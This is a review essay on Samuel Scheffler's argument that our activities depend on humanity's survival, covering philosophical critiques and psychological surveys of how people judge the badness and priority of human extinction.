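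Rulli (2021), in *On value dependence and meliorative projects*, compares the end of humanity with the death of one person. Someone with only a few months to live can still find much of value in them, so Rulli asks why humanity should be any different. A defender of Scheffler can answer that the dying person still has the collective afterlife. She can leave her garden to a neighbour and assume that others will carry on her work. That explains why some of her projects keep their value, but not why she enjoys a last visit from an old friend, which would be just as precious if nobody were going to outlive them both.

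Rulli's other objection concerns what she calls meliorative projects, which aim to make things better. She agrees that their value depends on there being future people to benefit, but denies that this counts in favour of those people existing. A lifeboat is useful only if there are shipwrecks, but that is no reason to want shipwrecks. Likewise, a cure for cancer gives us no reason to want people who will get cancer. The dependence claim can therefore be true of such projects without by itself giving us a reason to keep humanity going. Rulli still agrees with Scheffler that many of our activities presuppose humanity's survival and that we are already committed to it.

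### What has to survive

Seana Shiffrin's commentary in the book, "Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?", distinguishes wanting the particular things we value to last from wanting people to go on valuing things, whatever those turn out to be. The difference affects how much would be lost in an infertile world. Earthquake engineers might give up their research and devote themselves to music or to looking after the old. They would still value things, though different ones, and their lives might be no emptier than before.

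For Scheffler this change would itself be a serious loss, because someone who values a thing has a stake in what happens to it. He describes valuing as a way of resisting the passage of time by deciding what matters and trying to hold on to it. But he does not insist that later generations keep everything as it was. Cholbi thinks that Scheffler, in his reply to Shiffrin, seems to retreat from the view that the wish to preserve what we value is fundamental to our reaction to extinction.

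Scheffler thinks a tradition is valuable partly because it connects past, present and future people. Cholbi offers an alternative, on which a tradition of doing something is valuable only because the thing is worth doing, and it makes no difference when anyone does it. On this view, time is like a space in which valuable things can happen, and no part of it is more important than any other.

If this alternative is correct, extinction would prevent an enormous amount of future value without making a concert tonight any less valuable. Scheffler could reply that the alternative leaves out what it is like to be committed to something. A monk who copies manuscripts for his monastery's library sees himself as keeping them safe for later readers, and would not be content to hear that copying is just a worthwhile way to spend an afternoon. That is true of the monk, but much of what people do is more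 like the concert, in that they don't do it for the sake of later generations.

### Alvy Singer's homework

Humanity will certainly end some day, which raises an awkward question for anyone who thinks the value of our activities depends on its survival. Scheffler approaches it through Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* (1977). Nine-year-old Alvy Singer has stopped doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. His mother takes him to a doctor, who tells him this won't happen for billions of years.

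Scheffler thinks the scene is funny because the end is so remote. If the universe were going to end soon after Alvy's natural death, Alvy might have a point. Scheffler isn't sure that we have a reason for treating the two cases so differently. He suggests that we don't know how to fit billions of years into our thinking about what matters, since we judge importance on a much smaller scale.

This explains our calm but doesn't justify it. If we are untroubled only because we can't grasp the numbers, an astronomer who grasps them better ought to despair. Wolf draws the opposite lesson from the scene. Alvy has ample time and reason to do useful homework before a distant end, and she thinks the same would hold if the end were near. In a footnote, Scheffler mentions the philosopher James Lenman, who argues that because humanity must die out eventually, it makes no difference from an impersonal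 perspective when it does. Lenman adds that each generation still has good reasons of its own to prefer that it happen later.

Scheffler could have given a better answer for projects with a goal. If a cure will take sixty years to find, nobody can find it when humanity has only fifty years left, but a billion years leaves plenty of time to find and use it. People can reasonably care whether humanity ends before or after the benefits arrive. But this answer doesn't help with activities that supposedly get their value from being part of a continuing history.

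Mark Johnston, writing in the Boston Review, argues that such activities lead to a regress. He begins with a mother at a dinner party who said that nobody can flourish unless they have children who flourish. The last human beings will have no children, so by her rule they will not flourish. Their parents then don't flourish either, and the same applies to every generation back to the first, which implies that nobody has ever flourished. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones and collapses when no more investors join.

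The same reasoning applies to the claim that people can lead valuable lives only if some later people do. It doesn't apply to the weaker claim that people can lead valuable lives only if humanity continues after them. On the weaker claim, the last generation is in trouble but the one before it is safe, because it does have successors. (If each generation needs ten more to follow it, the last ten are in trouble.)

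Johnston doubts that anyone can accept only the weaker claim. He imagines a future in which Mafia-like families fight across the galaxy, or one in which humans exist only as docile food for aliens. He finds both at least as demoralising as no future at all. So whatever persuades us that we need successors should also persuade us that their lives must be worth living, which starts the regress.

Simone de Beauvoir's early work risks a similar regress. As Altshuler explains it, she thought that everything we achieve is only a starting point for other people. An engineer builds a bridge hoping that others will use it, and a rabbi teaches the Talmud hoping that his pupils will go on to teach it. A project stays meaningful, on this view, only if someone else can take it up. Members of the last generation could do this for one another for a while, but the last person alive would have nobody to take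 up her projects. If that made them meaningless, and other people's projects needed meaningful successors, the loss of meaning would pass back from person to person as well as from generation to generation.

Johnston denies that all value depends on the future. He points to the joy of eating, talking to friends, making love, listening to stories and using one's mind, and to the value of helping people in distress now. In his view, such joy is a fitting response to something good and doesn't need later generations to confirm it. He thinks Alvy's real problem is an inability to enjoy anything. In an earlier paper, *Human extinction and the value of our efforts*, Trisel (2004) likewise holds that people can find their efforts significant however long humanity lasts, if they judge them by reasonable standards and don't demand a permanent effect.

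This answer allows the value of our activities to depend partly on the future. Suppose that each generation's activities have 10 units of value of their own, plus half the value of the next generation's activities. The last generation's activities then have 10 units, those of the generation before it have 15, those of the one before that have 17.5, and the totals for earlier generations approach 20. In general, if each generation's activities have independent value *s* and gain a fraction *d* of the value of the next generation's, with *d* less than one, the total for earlier generations approaches *s*/(1 − *d*). If *s* is zero, no generation's activities have any value, which is Johnston's regress.

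The numbers are invented, and value may not add up so neatly, but they illustrate how an approaching end could matter a great deal while a distant one hardly matters at all. The last generation loses half the value it would have had if humanity went on for ever, while a generation living a million years earlier loses almost nothing. On these assumptions, Alvy should do his homework, and people in an infertile world would be right to feel that their activities had lost some of their value.

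The evaluative and justificatory theses therefore hold only in a limited form. They are convincing for projects that would mostly benefit people not yet born, and for attempts to keep a tradition or community going. They fail for relief from pain, comfort and many ordinary pleasures, and no version that makes all value depend on valuable lives in the future can be right unless nothing has ever had any value. Art and scholarship are less clear cases. They would probably keep much of their value, and how much they lost would depend on whether a book or painting is worth more because it belongs to a continuing history. Scheffler believes it is, but on Cholbi's alternative it is not. The attitudinal thesis could be true even if the critics are right about all this, since people may lose heart without good reason.

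## Do unborn strangers matter to us more than our own survival?

Even if people in an infertile world would be wrong to lose heart, their reaction might still reveal what matters to them. Scheffler relies on this when he argues for the comparison claim. He notes that everyone now alive will be dead in a little over a century, yet this is "not even on anybody's list of the major problems facing the world".

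The only change in the infertility scenario is that no new people will be born, but if the afterlife conjecture is true, people would regard this as a catastrophe. Scheffler concludes that, in certain "functional and motivational respects", the birth of people we will never know matters more to us than our own survival or the survival of the people we love.

Scheffler also reaches this conclusion by comparing the collective afterlife with the personal one promised by religion. He says that most people who don't believe in a personal afterlife "carry on quite nicely". They fall in love, throw themselves into their work and mind a great deal when things go badly. Yet many people have thought that life would have no purpose without a personal afterlife, which they hope will reunite them with the dead and bring justice to those who got none on earth. According to the afterlife conjecture, people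 who stopped believing in the collective afterlife would not carry on so well. Scheffler infers that our ordinary lives depend more on confidence in humanity's survival than on confidence in our own, although only a personal afterlife would save us from death.

Scheffler's forced choice tests what we would do, as well as what we depend on. He would rather die early and leave humanity alive than live longer as the only person on earth. But he would also rather die at once with everybody else than live on alone. Nobody would benefit from that second choice, so his dread of living alone could explain both answers.

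In Kolodny's version of the choice, you reach old age and humanity perishes when you do. This removes the loneliness but not the billions of victims, since everyone else alive at your death would still die with you. Someone who chose to die early might be thinking of those people, not the unborn. To test how much the unborn matter to you, we could imagine an infertile world where births would resume if you died thirty years early. Some people would surely accept, perhaps partly to cheer up everyone else, but it is far from obvious that most would accept without hesitation.

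### Less flattering explanations

Scheffler considers several possible explanations for the last generation's despair that have little to do with the unborn. Perhaps, for example, we are calm about our own deaths only because we know they are inevitable. He replies that people in the infertile world also know that extinction is inevitable, and it devastates them anyway.

Perhaps people in the infertile world are only reacting to a shock. Most of them grew up expecting humanity to continue, whereas we learn as children that we will die, and plan our lives accordingly. Scheffler agrees that this would make the news worse, and that we would be badly shaken if we had thought we were immortal and found out in middle age that we weren't. But he doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would be much better off. He thinks it at least as likely that they would never gain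 confidence in the value of their activities.

This is only a guess, and the nearest real case counts against it. Children grow up knowing that they and everyone they love will die, and they usually gain that confidence anyway. Johnston argues that we have learned to love our friends and family as people who will die, so we have partly allowed for their deaths, at least when they don't die young. We have never thought of humanity as having a familiar life span, so its approaching end would be a different kind of catastrophe. This doesn't mean that anonymous future people matter more to us than the people we love.

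Hiller adds that we are less calm about death than we seem. Almost every death leaves somebody grieving, but people die at different times, so no single event sets off mass hysteria. Some campaigners for longer lives call human mortality a catastrophe.

In a footnote, Scheffler discusses the philosopher Dan Moller, who drew on evidence that people are surprisingly resilient after losing a husband or wife. Scheffler points out that Moller is writing about losses that have already happened, while he is writing about losses that people foresee. The evidence still matters for Scheffler's argument, because if widows and widowers recover better than we would expect, the last generation might also recover from learning that it is the last better than a novelist would expect.

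Another explanation is that infertility would mean the end of society, whereas the deaths of everyone now alive would not. Scheffler accepts this but thinks it only restates his point. In this scenario, the end of society wouldn't shorten the life of anyone now living. It would be the absence of new people to replace them, so anyone appalled by it is appalled by that absence.

This reply works only if the end of society would do no other harm to people already alive, and it obviously could. The youngest would grow old in a world with no working economy and nobody to care for them. Expecting this, they might be less willing to support their parents, who might then be less willing to support the grandparents. Everyone would then have a selfish reason to dread the future. Scheffler thinks this argument has some merit. To test whether selfish reasons fully explain the dread, he imagines robots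 programmed to keep the last generation comfortable until the end. He finds it incredible that people with such robots would face the extinction of humanity as calmly as we face our own deaths.

That seems right, but people in P. D. James's novel have no such guarantee, which is why they hoard goods, as Hiller noticed. Once we add the robots, or assume with Timmerman that people go on meeting their obligations, we can no longer treat the misery in the novel as a prediction of what would happen, because some of it comes from fears that these assumptions remove.

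### Two losses at once

Hiller's main objection would stand even if Scheffler could answer all of this. It is that people in the infertile world face two losses, since they will die, as we will, and nobody will come after them. Scheffler shows at most that the two losses together would be catastrophic, not which of them is worse.

To separate them, Hiller starts from a world with neither loss, where everyone now alive lives for as long as we expect humanity to last and new generations keep arriving. He says this world is worth 11,000 to us, an invented number. If we take away our extra years, we get the world as it is, where we live for about eighty years and others follow us. Hiller values this at 10,000. If we then take away the new generations, we get the infertile world, which he values at 100.

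| Our generation lives on indefinitely | New generations follow | Value to us |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 11,000 |
| No | Yes | 10,000 |
| No | No | 100 |
| Yes | No | Unknown |

Losing our extra years counts as a loss of 1,000, and losing our successors counts as a loss of 9,900. Successors seem to matter to us almost ten times as much as our own indefinite survival, which would prove Scheffler right.

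But this reasoning assumes that each good has a fixed value, whatever else we have, so that having both is worth the sum of the two. Hiller shows that this can be false by imagining someone who crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Having all the fruit is worth 110 to her. Having only the apples or only the oranges is worth 100, since either would keep her alive, and having no fruit is worth 0, because she will die. If she loses the apples and then the oranges, the first loss reduces the value of what she has by 10 and the second by 100. She would be wrong to conclude that oranges are ten times as valuable as apples, because if she had lost the oranges first, the same reasoning would have led her to conclude the opposite.

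Scheffler always takes away our own survival first. To rank the two losses, we also need the value of the missing world, in which our generation lives on indefinitely but nobody comes after us. If the values simply add up, that world is worth 1,100. But if it is worth 10,500, Hiller's other three numbers stay the same and the infertile world is still a catastrophe, while starting from the best world, we would lose only 500 by giving up our successors and 1,000 by giving up our extra years.

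The objection is strongest if our own survival could serve the same purpose for us as having successors, and for many of the activities Scheffler discusses, it could. An engineer who strengthens bridges against earthquakes wants people to cross them safely in five hundred years, but if people lived that long, they could be the same people who cross them today. The members of a tradition could likewise keep it going themselves.

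Scheffler comes close to accepting this when he writes about religious believers. He allows that believing in either afterlife, personal or collective, may be enough to secure a person's ability to lead a value-laden life. He welcomes this because it shows that we need some future beyond our own deaths. But if either afterlife would be enough, the two are related in the same way as the apples and the oranges, and we can't infer that the collective one matters more.

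A defender of Scheffler might reply that fruit is only a means to staying alive, whereas people matter in their own right and can't replace one another. Hiller answers that future people are easier to replace than present ones. We wouldn't think it a tragedy if a different set of people came to exist in the future, provided there were as many of them and their lives were as good, but we can't replace a friend like that. This shows that some future people could take the place of others, but not that we could take the place of all of them, which someone who thinks humanity needs children would deny.

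### Fairer comparisons

Hiller's simplest proposal is to ask whether we would give up all future generations so that our own could live on indefinitely. Our answer might be distorted because we have already planned our lives around having successors. He therefore imagines people who have long known that they will probably die without successors, until a benevolent deity offers them either successors or indefinite survival. He also imagines people who have both until a malevolent deity forces them to give one up. Finally, he asks whether it would be a catastrophe if a generation that expected to live on indefinitely without successors learned that it was going to die, and whether this would be worse than infertility would be for us.

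If only the toy numbers mattered, we would answer all these questions the same way. We would prefer our own survival if the missing world were worth more than 10,000, and successors if it were worth less. Real people may be less consistent, because losing something can feel worse than never getting it.

Hiller suspects that most people would choose their own generation each time. He recognises that some might prefer successors only because they expect an endless life to become tedious, which wouldn't mean that they cared more about strangers. He calls his answers armchair conjectures and acknowledges evidence for the other side. The psychologist Erik Erikson wrote in 1950 about generativity, a concern for later generations that people tend to develop as they get older, and a large literature on it has grown since.

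Johnston complains instead that Scheffler describes the end of humanity vividly but mentions the deaths of our loved ones only as a consequence of everyone's being mortal. To correct this imbalance, he imagines that everyone you care about is in a prison that will be bombed in sixty minutes. You can save them, but if you do, a doomsday device will wipe out humanity after they have all died natural deaths.

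Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because future people would vastly outnumber your friends, so a little goodwill towards each future person could decide the matter. Johnston therefore imagines that you belong to a tribe that makes up half of humanity and has become infertile. If it is destroyed now, the other half will restore the population within about four generations, and humanity will last for three more after that. He asks how much these extra generations would matter to you if everyone you know had to die for them to exist. Johnston doesn't know how he would choose, but he knows that some people would find the loss of their tribe more demoralising than the later end of humanity.

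Altshuler thinks the answer isn't obvious either, but he doubts that the survival of a humanity with no connection to our culture would help us much. If those people had no interest in our projects, he thinks our lives would still lack meaning. That would be a problem for Scheffler, who thinks we care about humanity as well as our own groups.

### Surviving through other people

In an earlier paper, Altshuler argues that we have no fair way to compare our own survival with humanity's, because we chose our projects as mortals. We have little time, so we take up work that others can continue, and then depend on there being others to continue it. A fair comparison would involve people who grew up immortal and suddenly became mortal. They might have set out to record the death of every star, or to sail around the universe to see whether it was infinite. Losing their immortality would wreck those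 plans as thoroughly as universal infertility would wreck ours.

So far this is close to Hiller's objection, but Altshuler goes further. He thinks our concern for the collective afterlife is itself a concern for personal survival. Most of us want to leave traces of ourselves behind, such as children, books or other people's memories of us. We want these traces to express who we were, which nail clippings kept in a museum would not do, and they can express this only if later people respond to them.

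Altshuler uses the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain a sense in which we could literally survive like this. Parfit held that a person's survival consists in connections between mental states, as when someone remembers an experience or carries out an earlier intention, so survival can be a matter of degree. Death breaks the most direct connections, but people may go on remembering your life or acting on your advice. On Altshuler's reading, you partly survive in them. If Parfit was wrong and none of this counts as survival, our wish to survive this way would be irrational, but Altshuler thinks the wish could still be what makes us care about the future.

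In his later essay, he finds a similar idea in "Death in the Nuclear Age", which the political thinker Hans Morgenthau published in 1961. Morgenthau thought that as people stopped believing in an immortal soul, they tried to make the world they left behind immortal instead, and that nuclear war would destroy this substitute too.

Altshuler's account fits an ambitious novelist better than it fits most people, who can expect to be forgotten within a few generations. He replies that future people don't need to remember us, as long as they care about some of the things we care about. But if a gardener survives in this sense whenever someone two thousand years from now enjoys gardening, then her wish to survive hardly differs from a wish that people will enjoy gardening. We could tell the two wishes apart by asking her to choose between being famous until humanity dies out in five hundred years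 and being forgotten at once while humanity flourishes for a million. If she mainly wants to leave traces of herself, she should choose fame.

Altshuler has never claimed that the desire to survive is our only reason for caring about later generations, and in the 2020 essay he says that Scheffler would be right to reject that claim. He suggests there that we may want to overcome death partly because we want to be among future people. He now thinks it matters less which of the two concerns is stronger. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, offers Scheffler a way to do without traces. He thinks our attachment to humanity's future gives us reason to abhor extinction, whether or not we contribute anything to that future.

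### The limit on egoism

Scheffler also draws a more modest conclusion, that we are less selfish than we suppose. If people with full lives ahead of them and robots to look after them would still be appalled that no one else was going to be born, they must care about something besides themselves and their friends. This would be true even if they minded the prospect of their own deaths more.

According to Johnston, both Wolf and Frankfurt think that even this goes too far. If the end of humanity would ruin our ability to value things, each of us has a self-regarding reason to hope it won't happen. A father also has a self-regarding reason to hope that his daughter doesn't die, since grief would ruin his life, but he would grieve only because he loves her. Similarly, a selfish reason to avoid despair doesn't explain why we would despair. Johnston's own worry is more serious. We might be content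 for humanity to last only a few generations after us, and then we could be untroubled by the prospect of terrible global warming after that. Our concern for other people would be real, but it would extend only to those few generations.

Hiller doubts that the concern is real. He discusses a story in which Abraham Lincoln stops his coach to rescue some struggling pigs, then explains that he would otherwise have felt bad all day. The philosopher Joel Feinberg replied that Lincoln wouldn't have felt bad unless he already cared about the pigs. Hiller thinks whether Lincoln's concern was real depends on what else is true of him. Lincoln might gladly take a pill to get rid of the feeling, or tell his driver to avoid struggling animals in future. On some theories, what we value is what we want ourselves to care about, so this Lincoln wouldn't value the pigs. Hiller suggests that people who absorb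 themselves in their phones, families and jobs may be avoiding their concern for others in a similar way.

Suppose people in an infertile world could take a pill that stopped them minding that humanity was about to end, without changing any of their beliefs. Those who took it might only be tired of being miserable, as a widow might be. But anyone who refused because she thought humanity deserved to be mourned would value its survival by Hiller's own test.

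Hiller also considers the objection that his comparisons are irrelevant because nobody can offer us indefinitely long lives. He answers that Scheffler set out to uncover our deepest values, and that if we care more about ourselves at a still deeper level, we shouldn't be very motivated to help future generations. The first half of this answer is fair, because it undermines the comparison claim, but the second half doesn't follow. We are going to die anyway, so we are like the traveller after she has lost her apples. She still has good reason to look after her oranges, even if she would have been just as happy with the apples.

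## How bad do people think human extinction would be, and why?

Scheffler and his critics mostly rely on guesses about what people care about. Psychologists have begun asking people directly, starting with whether human extinction would be bad at all. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found that 78% of 183 Americans called it bad when the only other answer was "not bad". In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) added a neutral option and asked about extinction in the next hundred years. In two American samples, 69% and 66% still called it bad, as did 70% of a Chinese sample. Most of the others thought it would be neither good nor bad, and fewer than one in ten thought it would be good.

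Scheffler writes about people who expect no personal afterlife, and they may be a small part of any American sample. In YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), a survey of 1,101 adults, 19% thought life after death probably or definitely doesn't exist, and another 16% weren't sure.

People seem to mind the prospect of extinction a fair amount. In both teams' American surveys, they rated how bad it would be at about 5.6 on average, on scales from 1 to 7. Schubert and colleagues found that people who expected a better future for humanity tended to judge extinction to be worse (a correlation of 0.51, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This suggests that people were thinking about what extinction would prevent as well as the deaths it would cause.

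### Parfit's three outcomes

Anything that killed everybody would be terrible for its victims, so a person could call extinction bad without caring about future generations. To separate the two concerns, Schubert and colleagues adapted a thought experiment from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He predicted that most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because humanity could recover from the first and have a very long future.

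The psychologists replaced peace with "no catastrophe", left the cause of the disaster open, and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last were then asked whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

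The researchers randomly assigned each of 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States to one of five versions of this task. The control version described only the outcomes above. Another replaced people with zebras, and a third had the catastrophe sterilise people instead of killing them. In the fourth, the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, pointing out that humanity could recover if some people survived but would have no future if nobody did. In the last, they told participants that, unless everyone died, humanity would go on to live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness.

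| Version | Britain: uniquely bad | United States: uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% |

These percentages leave out the 8% to 22% of participants, depending on the version, who didn't give the expected ranking and so never answered the second question. Some of them may have thought it worse for a fifth of humanity to survive among the ruins than for nobody to survive. Even if we count all of them as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British figures range from 19% in the control version to 67% in the utopian one, and the American figures from 16% to 60%.

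Parfit's prediction was right, but someone can give humanity's future a lot of weight and still not find extinction uniquely bad by this test. Suppose that each 1% of humanity killed counts as one unit of badness, and that losing humanity's whole future adds *F* units. The step from no catastrophe to 80% dead then counts for 80, and the step from there to extinction counts for 20 + *F*, so extinction is uniquely bad only if *F* is greater than 60. Someone who thought that losing the future was as bad as the violent deaths of half the people on earth would join the majority who didn't find extinction uniquely bad. So would many people who doubted that the survivors could rebuild, because they would think that a catastrophe that killed 80% already put the future at risk.

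The low figures in the control version therefore show only that most people don't give the future more weight than nearly five billion deaths, at least when they answer without further prompting. They may still give it some weight.

Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The responses about zebras support the claim about victims. Presumably few participants value the zebra species more than their own, but they probably feel less for each dead zebra, so the loss of the species stands out more. The reminder about long-term consequences supports the claim about neglect. In both countries, it roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, even though anyone can work out that an extinct species has no future.

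The utopian version is harder to interpret because it changed several things at once, any of which could have swayed people. It guaranteed that humanity would recover and that life would be wonderful, and it added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture for ever. Participants may also have taken the heavy emphasis on the future as a hint about what the researchers wanted to hear. But they didn't simply go along with the researchers, since after the plain reminder half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans still thought the first 80% of deaths made the bigger difference.

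The researchers also gave the control and utopian versions to two less typical groups. Among students at Oxford, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the control version and 77% in the utopian one. The other group was 71 people who considered reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects) the most important cause. Even in the control version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may be a key motive for people who devote themselves to preventing extinction. People in this group may also have come to that judgement after joining the effective altruism movement, where Parfit's argument is familiar, because the researchers recruited them through the movement's newsletter and related online groups.

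### When nobody dies

The sterilisation version comes closest to Scheffler's infertility scenario, in which humanity dies out although nobody dies early. If people cared about the future and only the thought of people dying distracted them from it, we might expect a large majority to find universal sterility uniquely bad, but only 47% of the British participants and 29% of the Americans did.

The British figure is still about twice as high as in the control version. In America the increase was ten percentage points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059, when it should be below 0.05). The reported *p* matches a test with a cautious adjustment called a continuity correction. Without that adjustment, the same counts give a *p* of about 0.04. The result doesn't show that the change made no difference to Americans, because the data fit anything from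 almost no effect to an increase of about twenty points.

So many people may still have thought the step to 80% was bigger because mass sterilisation also has victims, since billions of people who wanted children could no longer have them. By the same arithmetic as before, the step to 100% is worse only if losing humanity's future outweighs the sterilisation of a further 60% of the population. That should be easier than outweighing their deaths, which makes it more striking that so many people chose the step to 80%. But the description said only that people could not have children, and participants had to work out for themselves that humanity would die out. None of the five versions combined sterilisation with the reminder about long-term consequences, although that combination would have been closest to Scheffler's story.

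Even that version would not have tested the afterlife conjecture, because Schubert and colleagues asked people to compare outcomes morally, whereas Scheffler predicts how living through one of them would affect people's confidence in the value of their own activities. A biologist might judge that sterilising the first 80% of humanity matters more morally than sterilising the last 20%, because it ruins more people's hopes, and still find her research pointless in a world where nobody could have children. A follower of Parfit might think extinction uniquely bad because it would prevent trillions of happy lives, yet remain content with his own activities in such a world.

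The two questions are indirectly connected. If Scheffler is right, despair at universal sterility would spoil the remaining decades of everyone alive, including people who would have been sterile anyway. If only 80% were sterile, they could still count on other people's children to carry on after them. Anyone who foresaw the despair at universal sterility would have an extra reason to judge the step from 80% to 100% much worse. Most participants either didn't expect it or didn't think of it. Scheffler could accept that they didn't think of it, but then the result would give him no support.

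### The reasons people give

Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans to rate the strength of various reasons why extinction would be bad. The most popular were that humanity would lose all the progress it had made, that we would fail in our duty to protect future generations, and that the people dying would suffer.

The loss of progress fits well with Scheffler's conservative dimension of valuing. A person who minds that medicine and music will disappear is attached to something that already exists, and isn't necessarily thinking about how many more happy people there could be. The duty to future generations is a moral reason, and many people may accept it without feeling that their own lives depend on anyone coming after them. None of the three favourite reasons is that our present activities would lose their point.

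Suffering evidently affects many people's answers. In a separate sample of 251 Americans, most imagined extinction as a catastrophe that killed everyone alive and caused great suffering. They thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they thought both would be bad. Asking about painless extinction gives better evidence of concern for humanity itself than simply asking whether extinction is bad, because it rules out suffering, one of the main reasons for saying yes.

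*Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports another experiment by the same team. People compared possible futures that contained equal numbers of people and equal amounts of happiness. In one example, they chose between a future with a billion people alive at any time for 300 years and one with a million alive at any time for 300,000 years. People preferred the longer future with fewer people alive at once.

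This is hard to explain if all people want is as many happy lives as possible. It is also hard to reconcile with Cholbi's alternative to Scheffler, on which it makes no difference when valuable things happen. That view might still be correct, but it doesn't seem to describe how most people think. Other explanations are possible. A world of a million people may simply sound more pleasant than a crowded one, and people may feel that an end in 300 years is uncomfortably close to their own descendants.

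Coleman and colleagues planned a second experiment to test whether people prefer the longer future because it gives them a greater sense of personal meaning. That question is much closer to Scheffler's than whether extinction is bad or how much worse it is than near-extinction.

### A priority, but rarely the first

By Scheffler's definition, valuing humanity's survival includes seeing reasons to act for it. Many people say that somebody should act. When Coleman and colleagues asked whether reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", 63% of the American participants agreed. The median participant guessed that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing that risk and thought it should spend 11%.

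When the researchers asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues by importance, however, extinction came sixth on average. It ranked below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes.

Participants disagreed more about extinction than about any other issue on the list. Their ranks for it had a standard deviation of 2.73, compared with the 2.29 expected if they had ranked it at random from one to eight. With a spread that wide, many people must have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom, so its overall rank of sixth out of eight is a poor guide to how individuals ranked it.

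People can easily agree that something should come first when nothing is competing with it. A mother can sincerely say both that her health comes first and that her children come first, and discover which she puts first only when a hospital appointment clashes with a school play. But someone who cares a lot about humanity may still rank healthcare above preventing extinction, because she thinks that extinction is unlikely, that more spending would barely reduce the risk, or that people who are ill today have a stronger claim to help.

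Helplessness doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Of the 185 Americans in the first survey, 92% thought that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. In a later survey, 67% leaned towards agreeing that society could reduce it meaningfully this century. People were much less confident about individuals. Participants rated how far various groups could reduce the risk if they wanted to, and gave governments an average of 5.8 out of 7 and typical individual citizens 3.0. Someone who thinks this way can want humanity to survive and still see little reason to act personally.

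Perhaps people think extinction is too unlikely for preventing it to be the highest priority. Coleman and colleagues asked people how likely they thought extinction was within about a century, and then how likely it would have to be for prevention to become the highest priority.

| Sample | Median estimate of the chance | Median chance required for top priority |
|---|---|---|
| United States (185 people) | 5% | 30% |
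| China (143 people) | 15% | 40% |

The differences between the two countries were small enough to be due to chance. In both, most people (71% of the Americans and 64% of the Chinese) gave a lower estimate of the probability of extinction than the one they said would make preventing it the top priority.

The Americans' answers were inconsistent. In the same sample, 63% had agreed that preventing extinction should be the top priority, but 71% implied that it should not be, so at least a third held both views. Most people have probably never had to decide how much humanity's survival matters compared with anything else, and they work out an answer when asked.

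The required probabilities are also remarkably high. The researchers used expected value theory as a benchmark, which multiplies how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is. A 1% chance that everyone will die this century is then equivalent to about eighty million deaths, without counting future generations. Someone who requires a 30% chance is saying that a 25% chance of everyone dying should not be the top priority. There are respectable alternatives to expected value theory, and society might be unable to do much about the risk, but few participants had probably considered either point.

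We shouldn't read too much into the exact numbers. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a 2018 survey of 395 Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 1% within fifty years, 5% within a hundred and 20% within five hundred. The hundred-year figure matches the later American one. But a fifth of those participants put the hundred-year chance at zero, and few gave an answer between zero and 1%. The same paper reports that the researcher Spencer Greenberg had asked two groups of more than two hundred people an identically worded question the year before. The median was 1% in one group and 0.00001% in the other.

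People answer differently again when asked about the end of the world. Matthew Billet and his colleagues found that nearly a third of 1,409 Americans believed the world would end in their lifetime, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. Some people with such beliefs expect God to end it, and some think the end will be good. If they think the faithful will live on somewhere better, they may not be imagining human extinction.

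People's priorities are only weakly related to how likely they think extinction is. In the 2018 survey, people who thought it more likely tended to want the government to give it more attention, but the correlation was only about 0.18. A more recent poll found a similar gap for artificial intelligence. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. The title's claim that these voters don't care goes further than the evidence, because a voter who is struggling to pay the rent may choose two other issues and still care very much whether humanity survives.

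### What prompting changes

If people's priorities follow from their beliefs about probabilities and stakes, changing those beliefs should change the priorities. Coleman and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In one, 1,000 Americans said how likely extinction would have to be to deserve the highest priority, and half of them first answered the same question about a risk to a city of a million people. The researchers hoped the comparison would show people how much more was at stake if everybody died. It seems to have worked, since the median answer about extinction was 9.5% in that half and 20% in the other.

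Participants then said whether they would give limited resources to preventing extinction or to each of five ordinary issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the other issue) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction prevention). The average was 0.54 in the control group and 0.64 in the group that had thought about the city, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In the other experiment, some of the 568 participants took a short course in expected value reasoning, which taught them to estimate how likely an event was and how much harm it would do, and then multiply the two. One example was an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands of people unless society prepared for it. Most learned the method well, and 85% got at least two of three practice questions right. Yet their priorities were almost identical to those of people who hadn't taken the course (−0.69 and −0.68).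 The course did lower the median estimate of the chance of extinction, which was 5% among those who took it and 12% among those who didn't. The researchers had hoped it would raise the estimate.

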